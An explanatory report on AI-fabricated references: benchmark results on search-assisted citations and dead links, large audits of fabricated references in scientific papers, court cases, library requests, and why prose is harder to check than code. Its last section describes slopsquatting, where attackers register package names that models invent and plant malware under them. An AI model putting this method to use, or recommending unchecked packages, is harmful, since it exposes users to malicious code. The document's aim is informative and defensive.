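A model with search can copy a reference from the publisher's record instead of recalling it. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They supplied the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for each reference in BibTeX, a format many scientists use for reference lists. The models ran a search for 97% of the entries. They got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field.

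Accuracy depended mostly on how well known the paper was. The recent papers date from 2025 and 2026, so most were too new for the models to have learned.

| Field | Highly cited papers | Little-cited papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 97% | 90% | 80% |
| Title | 91% | 74% | 72% |
| Year | 99% | 88% | 67% |
| Journal or conference | 97% | 88% | 67% |
| DOI | 90% | 73% | 52% |
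| Pages | 93% | 75% | 41% |
| All fields | 93% | 82% | 65% |

The first two rows overstate the models' accuracy, because the request already contained the title and the first author. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every author's surname, accuracy on authors fell from 91% to 80%.

If search fully replaced memory, the three columns would be about equal. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that models often find the right paper but then write its details from memory. They couldn't confirm this because the companies' search tools don't show where each detail came from. Search quality also matters. On recent papers, Gemini 3 Flash got 83% of the fields right, compared with 57% for GPT-5 and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

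Most of these errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the fields, got another 3.5% partly right, invented 1.8%, and took 1.0% from a different paper. Only 14 of the 1,372 faulty entries had three or more fields from another work. Once the models could search, the problem was largely errors in real references instead of fabricated ones.

#### Copying from a database

Rao and Callison-Burch also tried a fix, a small program called clibib that fetches the record from bibliographic databases so that no model has to write it. They first let GPT-5 and Claude call the program while the models searched. The share of correct fields rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but the models introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields that had been correct before.

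The models did better when they corrected a finished entry against a separately fetched record. Across all three models, 91.5% of fields and 78.3% of whole entries were right after correction, and the models introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been right.

However, the comparison gives the separate method an advantage, because in that method the program looked papers up by the web address or DOI in the study's own records, whereas models that called the program themselves first had to find the DOI. Someone who already has the right DOI can export the publisher's record directly and doesn't need a model to write the reference.

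### Links that lead nowhere

Chatbots with search usually cite web pages rather than journal articles. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the links from eight models with search and two research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the links did not open. Some dead links lead to pages that once existed, so the researchers counted a dead link as invented only if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of the page. By this measure, 3–13% of all links were invented.

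They describe these rates as lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete. A real page that went offline before it was archived would count as invented, which pushes the rate up.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent had the highest rate of invented links, 13.3%, and gave about 113 links per report. OpenAI's agent gave 41 links per report and had an invented-link rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight models with search. Two agents are too few to show that agents in general invent more links. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had archived copies, so those links once led to real pages. For four of OpenAI's search models, no dead links had archived copies, which suggests that the models made up those addresses instead of copying them from search results.

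In a larger set of 168,021 links from three models, the share that did not open ranged from 5.4% for questions about business to 11.4% for theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst on healthcare, where 17.4% of its links failed.

Dead links are easy to fix, because a program can test them. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a link checker and let them replace the links that failed. In the final answers, the share of links the checker found broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker could not classify another 10–20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visits. The researchers opened a sample of 600 of these in a real browser and found that 11% were dead, so the true failure rate is probably a percentage point or two higher.

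The fix also needs a capable model. GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still broken.

### Research agents in 2026

More recent agents rarely invent references. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations from biomedical research agents and found that about 35 of the identifiers, or 0.7%, did not exist. More than 99% of the identifiers from Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 existed. The exception was GLM-5.1, at 84.7%, although the width of its confidence interval implies a sample of only about 150 citations. Its fabrications were mostly clinical trial registration numbers that it had supplied from memory.

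*BizSage* (2026) reports no fabricated references among 894 from a research agent of the same name. The agent's developers ran that test, but they also found few fabrications by competing agents (five by InternAgent-1.5 and two by EvoScientist). However, about 40% of InternAgent's valid references came from unrelated fields. *OpenBioRQ* similarly found agents citing real papers that did not support the claim, an error that checking whether the paper exists would miss.

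## Fabricated references in papers, courts and libraries

Tests measure how often models invent references, but not how many of those references reach print. Authors may check their references before they submit a paper, and editors may catch what the authors miss. Two large audits from May 2026 looked for fabricated references that nobody had caught.

### Two audits of scientific papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. (This is not the group of Zhao, Hooi and Ng, who studied longer reasoning.) The papers came from four collections. arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities) hold preprints, which authors post online before peer review. PubMed Central holds peer-reviewed biomedical articles, and the researchers took a 10%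 sample of its recent papers.

Their program looked up each title in two large indexes and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works and corrected titles the software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search found some of those.

A reference can go unmatched without being fabricated, for example because no index covers the work. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't call any single reference fabricated. They treat the unmatched share before 2023 as the normal level of error and count only the rise above it. If the share were, hypothetically, 0.5% in 2022 and 0.9% in 2025, the estimate for 2025 would be 0.4%.

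By August 2025 the actual excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming the trends continued to December, the researchers estimate 146,932 fabricated references for the year. The total is rough, because the data end in August and nearly two-thirds of that month's estimate comes from the PubMed Central sample.

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, tried to identify individual fabrications instead. They started with 2.47 million open-access papers that PubMed Central added between January 2023 and mid-February 2026, and kept the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, which links to a record in the main index of biomedical articles.

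A program compared each reference with the record behind its identifier. When the two differed, pattern-matching software and a language model discarded mismatches caused by formatting problems or loosely worded titles. The program then searched four databases for the remaining titles and counted a reference as fabricated if none had it. This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Three reviewers checked 500 entries and found that the system's precision was 91%, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 are not fabrications.

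The letter gives two rates that are easy to confuse. The first counts papers with at least one fabricated reference, and the second counts fabricated references per 10,000 papers. A paper with 18 fabricated references adds 1 to the first count and 18 to the second.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | The same, per 10,000 papers | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
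| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 21.8 | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

The often-repeated "twelvefold" increase is in fabricated references, from 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. The share of papers containing them rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026.

### Why the two counts differ

The papers in the *Lancet* audit had an average of 39 references that the program could check, so a rate of 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers is about 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for PubMed Central a few months earlier, about 20 times as much.

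Much of the gap probably comes from differences in which references each audit could check. Zhao and colleagues needed only a title to check a reference, while the *Lancet* audit excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier. Topaz and colleagues describe the excluded references as mostly websites, books and reports, but they would also include any fabricated article without an identifier. An article that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so the *Lancet* audit could detect a fabricated reference only if it carried another article's identifier.

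A reader's comment under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives an example of what the *Lancet* audit left out, a 2025 materials science paper with at least nine apparently invented references, some by "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". A search for reference lists containing both names turned up more than 300 other suspicious articles.

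The audits also set different standards of proof. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference only if it passed several filters, any of which could have discarded a fabricated one. They didn't estimate how many they missed. The excess in the other audit includes any increase in unmatched references after 2022, whatever the cause. If authors had started to cite more obscure works, or if the indexes were slow to add recent ones, the estimate would be too high. But the method also misses some fabrications, since it accepts any title that several papers cite, even if they copied it from one another.

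The 4,046 is best read as a minimum. The true number in PubMed Central is probably much closer to Zhao and colleagues' estimate, though their method can't identify individual fabricated references.

### A few in each of many papers

Most affected papers contain only one or two fabricated references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that this was true of 91% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit (2,564 of 2,810). At the other extreme, 18 of the 30 references checked in a 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique did not exist. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

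Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 1.4 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.02 points. On SSRN, which had more of the extreme cases, the increases were 7.4 and 2.0 points. The rise looks mostly like the work of many authors who accept a model's suggestions, most of them real, without checking every one, since a few dishonest authors can't account for most of these papers.

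Small teams and inexperienced researchers are more likely to publish fabricated references. Someone new to a field is less likely to notice an unfamiliar title. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. The difference was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. By 2025, these authors' output had risen to about the level of the comparison group.

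The names in fabricated references are often invented too. When a name matched a real researcher on arXiv, that person had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers cited in comparable real references. We would expect this if models fill in names from patterns in their training text, where prominent researchers appear most often. The real references in affected papers also favoured prominent researchers, which suggests that models influence who gets cited even when the references are real.

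### What moderation and peer review let through

Moderators at arXiv screen submissions but don't systematically check the references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these were fabricated, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Moderators seem to reject many such papers for other faults. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of all the fabricated references that authors submitted were in manuscripts that passed. (This is a share of references, not of papers.)

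Peer review removed few of the rest. The researchers found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. The figure leaves out preprints that journals rejected, some perhaps because of their references. It may also be too high if some unmatched works are real but missing from the indexes, since authors would have no reason to remove those references.

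Fabrication rates were markedly lower in the tenth of journals with the highest impact and markedly higher in the bottom tenth. In between, they varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

Publishers rarely correct the papers. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, they had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers, according to Retraction Watch. In most cases the publisher may not have known, but that excuse doesn't always apply. In November 2025, a Springer Nature journal printed a reference to a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to one of Retraction Watch's founders. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reported that the journal still hadn't updated the paper a year later.

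Google Scholar lists some works only because they appear in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that correspond to no real publication. A reader who searches for a fabricated title may find one of these entries and take it as confirmation that the work exists.

### How far the data point to AI

Neither audit observed anyone using a language model, so the evidence that AI caused the rise is circumstantial, though strong. In all four collections that Zhao and colleagues studied, the share of unmatched references was steady until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. Slow indexing would not easily produce such a sudden change. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more fabricated references. The correlation was 0.44, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between subfields,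 but the same relation held across individual papers.

According to Practical Neurology, Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause from their data. Changes in indexing might have contributed, as might paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. In 2025, one surgical journal published 11 papers that had the same two core co-authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total. Paper mills can also use language models, so the two explanations overlap.

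Some authors have admitted using AI. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain that listed about a dozen references, most of which were not in any public database. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault?"), report that the authors had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and had not checked the result. The authors apparently knew which papers they wanted, and looking up the identifiers in PubMed would have given them the correct references.

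Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial about academic freedom from the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* because the journal's editors, who had written it, could not say how several fake references got in. The overall rise in fabricated references is hard to explain without language models, but no one can tell from a single fabricated reference where it came from.

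If AI is the main cause, the rate of fabricated references should fall as models improve. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave recent models the prompts that had led GPT-3.5 to fabricate 55% of its references in 2023. The recent models rarely fabricated any, though some still did. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets these results as showing that the best current models fabricate almost no references, or none. The audits can't yet show whether this improvement has reduced fabricated references in published papers, because the later audit ends in February 2026 and papers typically appear 100 to 200 days after submission. Many authors also use older or cheaper models.

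### Conference papers

Fabricated references have also turned up at conferences, where machine learning researchers publish most of their work. Zhao and colleagues cite two searches in which GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, reported more than 50 hallucinations in papers for the 2026 ICLR conference and 100 in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Another search found 300 papers with fabricated references at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Zhao and colleagues point out that earlier searches mostly covered venues where authors use AI especially heavily, so the results may not apply to science in general.

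### Court filings

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). A federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It had 2,334 entries in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks reports that most involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. But large law firms have made the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 *New York Times* report in which Sullivan & Cromwell attributed errors in a court filing to AI.

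The count in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced false content, not the larger number of fake citations in court filings. It therefore misses invented cases that neither the judge nor the other side notices.

The number of cases Charlotin logged each quarter has begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, or about 200 for the whole quarter if the pace holds. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. Recent figures may still rise because the database relies partly on referrals, and some cases may take time to reach it. Charlotin also thinks the total is small, "all things considered".

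#### A case without a known culprit

On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two cases that did not exist. The lawyer admitted this and admitted that she had not checked the citations properly, but she could not explain how they got into the brief. She told the court she had not used generative AI to write that section.

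The court struck the two citations from the brief, along with the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. It did not decide where the citations came from, and did not need to, because lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a tracker of AI incidents nevertheless listed the case under generative AI, while accurately summarising the lawyer's denial. The denial doesn't prove that AI played no part. The judge in *Ayinde*, the London housing case, faced the same uncertainty.

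The client lost part of an appeal as a result. Penalties for lawyers vary. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge found fictitious citations in three filings in a Massachusetts insurance dispute. The judge barred the California attorney responsible from representing the plaintiffs and ordered payment of up to $10,000 towards the other side's legal costs. Lawyers can repeat the mistake even after being caught. Masnick writes in *ai hallucinations* that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

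### Official and consultants' reports

Reports by governments and companies usually reach the public without outside peer review, and nobody has audited their references on the scale of the scientific audits, so the evidence consists of individual cases. In late 2025, Retraction Watch found at least 14 fake references in a World Bank paper on obesity trends. Zhao and colleagues also cite an article in *Science* reporting that Trump administration officials had played down fake citations in a prominent government report on children's health. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of…* (Hale, 2026) describes hallucinated content in a publication by the consulting firm.

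Without an audit, nobody can say whether such reports do better or worse than journal articles. Zhao and colleagues expect them to do worse, because they lack the indexes and layers of review that science has.

### Requests to libraries and archives

A fabricated reference can also create work for librarians without appearing in print. A user copies the reference from a chatbot or finds it on a web page, as with the phantom article in Virginia, and asks a library to locate it.

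The Library of Virginia's figure of 15% covers all the emailed questions it attributes to ChatGPT. Only some of these ask for something that doesn't exist, so requests for invented works must make up a smaller share. The figure is also the library's own estimate, and it's hard to tell reliably from an email who or what wrote it. According to Vergano's report, the invented items include both published works and unique historical documents, and the library's staff find it much harder to establish that a unique document doesn't exist.

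In December 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross warned on its archives' website that AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, can produce false archival references. It said they may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms, and advised researchers to use the online catalogue or references in published scholarship instead.

The notice also says that a missing document doesn't mean that the Red Cross is withholding information. Archives have reason to say this because some users believe the chatbot, which gave them a title, a date and perhaps a shelf number, over a librarian whose search found nothing. Their suspicion has some basis, since many archives do keep some files closed. But a librarian who has already spent an hour looking may have to spend more time persuading the user that the document doesn't exist.

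The Library of Virginia expects to ask researchers to vet their sources before they send a request, and to say when a source came from AI. It also expects to limit how long its staff spend verifying sources. Such a limit disadvantages people with genuine but obscure references, because their requests look much like requests for invented ones.

### What journals, arXiv and courts require

Institutions mostly make authors responsible for checking. *PNAS* holds authors fully responsible for anything that generative AI contributes and requires them to verify it. Taylor & Francis sends papers with doubtful references back to their authors, and usually rejects a paper if such references make up more than a small proportion of the list or seriously affect the paper's integrity. arXiv has introduced its first sanctions for AI-related errors, according to The Decoder's *ai hallucinated citations are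 creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*.

Fewer publishers say they check references themselves. According to 李 and 梅, the *Science* journals already use automated tools for this, and a spokesperson said the journals had found no fake references in their published papers. PLOS, an open-access publisher, was still exploring its options in May 2026. Topaz and colleagues want every publisher to run such a check before peer review and to screen the papers it has already published.

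Editors disagree about what to do when they find a fabricated reference in a published paper. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of leading medical journals, argue in *The Lancet* that journals should retract such papers, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers and retractions would make other authors more careful. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision should depend on how much the study relies on the reference. Topaz agrees, and would retract the urinary surgery paper but would only correct a paper with a single incidental fabrication.

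Retraction would deter carelessness, but with thousands of papers affected, it would also remove many sound results because of a mistake in the introduction. Resnik's rule avoids this, but it requires someone to judge how much each paper depends on the nonexistent source. The opposing view also has some merit, since an author cannot have read a nonexistent paper, and a reader may reasonably doubt the other references.

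Intent also affects the penalty. PLOS doesn't automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent, which the author's institution has to investigate. In one such case, in December 2025, a journal retracted a paper on fertility in Hong Kong. The University of Hong Kong said that the professor responsible had asked for the retraction and resigned as associate dean, and that the first author, a doctoral student, would face its disciplinary procedure.

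## Why a claim in prose is harder to check than code

Journals and courts mostly leave it to authors to check their references, which takes time. Programmers who use the same models also encounter inventions, but they often find out within seconds, because a program that calls a nonexistent function fails when someone runs it. An invented fact in an essay produces no such error. For this reason, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) argued in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that invented functions and libraries are the least harmful hallucinations a model can produce.

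### An error message for an invented function

If a model writes a Python program that reverses a customer's name with `name.reverse()`, the program stops with the message "'str' object has no attribute 'reverse'" and the line number, because Python has this function for lists but not for text. The user can paste the message into the chat, and the model will probably fix the line. If the same model writes that a small-town historical society dates from 1924, when the true year is 1931, the user gets no error message.

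Willison's argument has four premises: code comes with an automatic test, running it takes little effort, the result shows where the fault is, and the model can use the result to correct itself. All four hold for `name.reverse()`, but each has limits.

- **The test is automatic.** Python looks up a function only when the program reaches that line. An invented function in the part that handles a full disk could go unnoticed for months. Languages such as Java and Rust catch most invented names earlier, when they compile the program.
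- **The test is cheap.** A small script runs in seconds. A program that deletes files or moves money needs a safe copy of the system to run in, and someone has to build it.
- **The result shows where the fault is.** This is true of a missing function. A wrong total at the bottom of an invoice doesn't show which of 300 lines caused it.
- **The model can correct itself.** Willison points to tools such as Claude Code, which write a program, run it and repair it without waiting for the user.

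The same kind of loop can work for prose when a program can test part of it. In the study by Rao and colleagues, GPT-5.1 removed nearly all its broken links this way, but a link checker would accept a working link to an irrelevant page.

### Code that runs and is wrong

Willison's claim covers only invented names. He thinks other mistakes in code are the real risk because they don't produce an error message. He also warns that neat code can make a programmer careless in the same way that a fluent answer from ChatGPT can.

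A model might write a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The function passes tests with 2023, 2024 and 2000 but is wrong about 2100, which is not a leap year. To test for this error, the programmer has to think of the exception.

Code can also contain factual claims. If a payroll program uses last year's tax rate, it runs without errors but gets every payslip wrong. A test won't catch the mistake if the same model wrote the test using the same rate. Someone has to look up the rate, just as they would if it appeared in a report.

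Chris Krycho, another software developer, replied to Willison a week later in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*. Willison had complained that developers lose confidence in a model after a single invented function, which he considers a tiny obstacle. Krycho agrees that these are the least dangerous errors, but thinks this is exactly why losing confidence is reasonable. He argues that a model that is wrong about something as basic as whether a function exists will surely get subtler things wrong too.

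The two agree about most of the facts and about the need to test code, but they disagree about whether an obvious error is evidence of hidden ones. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) gives Krycho some support, because it found that the models that invented the fewest software packages also scored highest on a test of code quality. But it compared models, so it doesn't show that one invented name makes the rest of a particular program less reliable.

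Krycho's point also applies to prose. A fabricated reference is one of the easier errors to find in a report, and finding one is a good reason to check the claims that have no reference.

### Five conditions for easy checking

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. The AI researcher Jason Wei (not the Wei who led the TruthRL study) calls this "asymmetry of verification" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei cites Brandolini's law, which says that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. The law is a quip rather than a measurement, and the ratio is probably much higher when a model can write a page in seconds.

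Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, a teacher can mark a competition problem at a glance, and with good tests, a programmer can check a solution without reading it. Someone has to write the key or the tests first, but they can then be reused for any number of attempts.

Jason Wei lists five conditions that make it easier to train a model on a task:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
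- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

The first four also describe what makes checking cheap for a person. Applied to four kinds of output, the conditions give roughly this picture:

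| Condition | Program with tests | Short answer | Reference | 1,000-word report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes, for what the tests cover | Usually | Usually for whether the work exists, less often for whether it supports the claim | For some claims |
| Speed | Seconds to minutes | Seconds with an answer key, otherwise a search | Seconds to look up, much longer to read | Hours |
| Scale | Yes | Yes, with an answer key | Yes for looking up, no for reading | Poor |
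| Low noise | As good as the tests | Good, with an answer key | Indexes are incomplete | Two checkers may disagree |
| Continuous reward | Share of tests passed | No | Share of details that are right | Share of claims supported, though some matter more than others |

A short answer in this table is easy to check only for someone who already has the answer key. AA-Omniscience has one, but a user asks about the historical society because they don't know the answer.

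Wei derives "verifier's law" from these conditions, which holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train a model to do it. The law generalises from past benchmarks, but it fits what researchers have managed to do about hallucination. The ternary reward in the TruthRL study works because a program can check whether each short answer is right. To reward true reports in the same way, a developer would first have to find out which claims in thousands of reports were true.

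### Taking a sentence apart

A checker can't look up a report as a whole and has to separate it into claims. Here is an invented sentence from a report about the historical society:

> Founded in 1931 by two retired teachers, it outgrew the old courthouse within a decade.

This sentence contains at least six claims: the year, the number of founders, their former profession, the society's use of the courthouse, its move within ten years, and lack of space as the reason for the move. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so the checker must replace "it" with the society's name and identify the courthouse.

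The checker then has to interpret the claims. The society may have held its first meeting in 1929 and registered as a charity in 1931, and either could count as its founding. "Outgrew" is a judgment about motive, and the members may also have objected to the rent.

Checking each claim requires a source outside the report. A computer can run a program, so the code itself supplies much of what a test needs. The sentence about the courthouse contains no evidence that it is true or false, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the society's minutes or an old newspaper. One source may cover several claims, or a single claim may take an afternoon to check.

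Sources also conflict, as they do about Mother Teresa's birthday. A checker who finds only one of the dates will confidently approve or reject the claim. Choosing between the dates requires judging which source is better, without an error message to help.

A report can mislead even if every claim in it is true. For example, if a report about a society leaves out that the society closed in 2019, checking each claim won't reveal the omission.

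### Existence and support

A reference needs an existence check, to see whether the cited work exists, and a support check, to see whether it supports the claim. The invented review of welded steel connections would fail the existence check, but a real review that contradicts the claim would pass it and fail only the support check.

Checking that a reference exists can take under a minute if it has a DOI. The checker opens the link and compares the title and authors with those in the reference, because a fabricated reference may use another article's DOI. Checking whether the source supports the claim takes longer. The checker has to obtain the text, find the relevant passage and judge whether it is enough to support the claim. A paper that found an effect in mice doesn't support a claim about patients, even if a quick search of the text finds all the key words.

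The same two checks apply to software packages, which are ready-made code that programmers install, usually from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. PyPI has a package with this name, so the recommendation passes the existence check, but the package formats plain-text tables and had its last release in 2012. The user needs `tabula-py` instead.

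#### Proving that something does not exist

A reliable catalogue entry shows that a work exists, but failed searches can't prove that it doesn't. The checker may have searched for a misspelled title, the index may not cover the journal, or the work may be a thesis that only one library holds.

Precise references are easier to refute. If a reference gives a journal, volume and article number, the checker can look in the journal's table of contents, which should be complete for that volume. If the table lists another article under that number, the reference is certainly wrong. The work might still exist under other details, in which case the reference is corrupted rather than fabricated. A reference to a letter "in a private collection" is almost impossible to refute because there is no table of contents to check.

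Package registries look like the ideal case, because an ordinary install command fails if the registry doesn't have the name. But the security researcher Aleksandr Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, shows how much care even this requires. Churilov looked up each name in two ways, repeated both at least 12 hours later, and counted a name as absent only if all four results agreed. Earlier versions of the study had relied on saved lists of packages and produced 3,445 suspected inventions. After the new checks and a clean-up of the data, 2,282 remained. Of the 1,163 that dropped out:

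- 696 were not package names at all, but fragments of code that the software had picked up by mistake.
- 231 were names that the registry would never accept.
- 161 belonged to packages that already existed when the model named them.
- 54 were correct import statements. Python programs often load a package under a different name from the one used to install it, for example `cv2` for `opencv-python`.
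- 21 remained uncertain.

A name can also be missing from a registry and still be correct. npm has no separate package named `@ember/service`, but the name works in programs built with the Ember framework because Ember's main package contains it. When Schipper checked the 34 package names that AI agents had tried to install on one computer in a month, the only missing one was a package Schipper had written but never published. An early version of the script also picked up the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries", and the registry had entries for all three.

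If proving absence is this fiddly with a complete public list, it is no surprise that librarians speak cautiously about journal articles.

### Forty claims and one test run

Suppose a 1,000-word report contains 40 claims that need checking, and each takes five minutes. Checking them all would take 200 minutes, whereas a program's tests might run in one minute.

This comparison makes code look easier to check than it is, because it leaves out the work of writing the tests. Suppose that work takes two hours. The model then revises both the program and the report four times, and each revision changes ten of the report's claims.

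| | Program | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tests | 120 minutes | None |
| Checking the first version | 1 minute | 200 minutes |
| Checking four revisions | 4 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Total | 125 minutes | 400 minutes |

If the checker couldn't tell which claims had changed and had to start again each time, the report would take 1,000 minutes to check. Code takes less time mostly because tests written once can check every later version, whereas an hour spent checking a claim about the courthouse doesn't help with the next claim. For a short script that someone will use once, writing tests may not be worth the time, and the advantage of code is then mostly the error messages it produces automatically.

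All these numbers are assumptions. The two totals also aren't directly comparable, because the 400 minutes for the report cover every claim, while the 125 minutes for the program cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test.

A hurried reader who can check only ten of 40 claims does better to start with those that would do the most harm if false. If two of the 40 are false, checking ten at random misses both 56% of the time (30/40 × 29/39).

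The time needed to check a claim also depends on what the writer supplies. If every claim came with a page number and an exact quotation, a check might take one minute instead of five, and checking the first version of the report would take 40 minutes. The model could invent the quotations too, but a reader could quickly catch that with a text search. A reader can also refuse to use a claim that would take too long to check, much as a programmer can reject code that is too tangled to test.

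### Invented packages

Willison's advice to run the code and see what happens works for an invented function inside the program, because calling it causes an error. But someone else can register an invented package name and upload malicious code under it, which security researchers call slopsquatting. The attacker asks models many programming questions, collects the names of packages that don't exist, registers one and waits for a model to recommend it to someone. A user who tests the recommendation by installing the package sees no missing-package error, and the installation can run the attacker's code immediately.

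Spracklen and colleagues ran the first large study of the problem, using 16 models and 576,000 code samples. The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of these did not exist. The average share was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-weight ones.

The two groups of models in that comparison differed in several ways. The commercial models were all versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers ran the open-weight models in quantized form, and all but one of these had 34 billion parameters or fewer. Size didn't explain everything, since the open-weight model with the lowest rate, 13.6%, was a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters.

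The models also often repeated the package names they invented. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Topaz and colleagues found that fabricated references rarely recur. This may be because a reference has many more parts to vary. A package name is often just two or three words, so an attacker can predict it.

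#### What later studies found

In April 2026 Churilov gave the same set of prompts to five newer models, and between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, at 4.8%, was no longer worse than the proprietary models. These rates are only roughly comparable with those from 2024, because Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model to list the packages it would need, while Churilov took names only from the import statements and install commands in the answers.

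Small models that run on a laptop still invent many package names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named, on average. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters produced about 101,000 package names, and 48% of them did not exist. Retrieval lowered the average to 11.5%. As with recall in general, the problem seems to come from small model size rather than open weights.

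All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Few people seem to have tried this so far. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%. At least one of those packages contained malware. Others may have come from researchers or from defenders who wanted to block an attack, but Churilov didn't inspect most of them. Models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

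Churilov had accidentally made the list of shared names public, but this had no detectable effect on registrations. About 1% of names were registered in each group (1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others). The study was too small to detect an increase unless the rate rose to about 10%.

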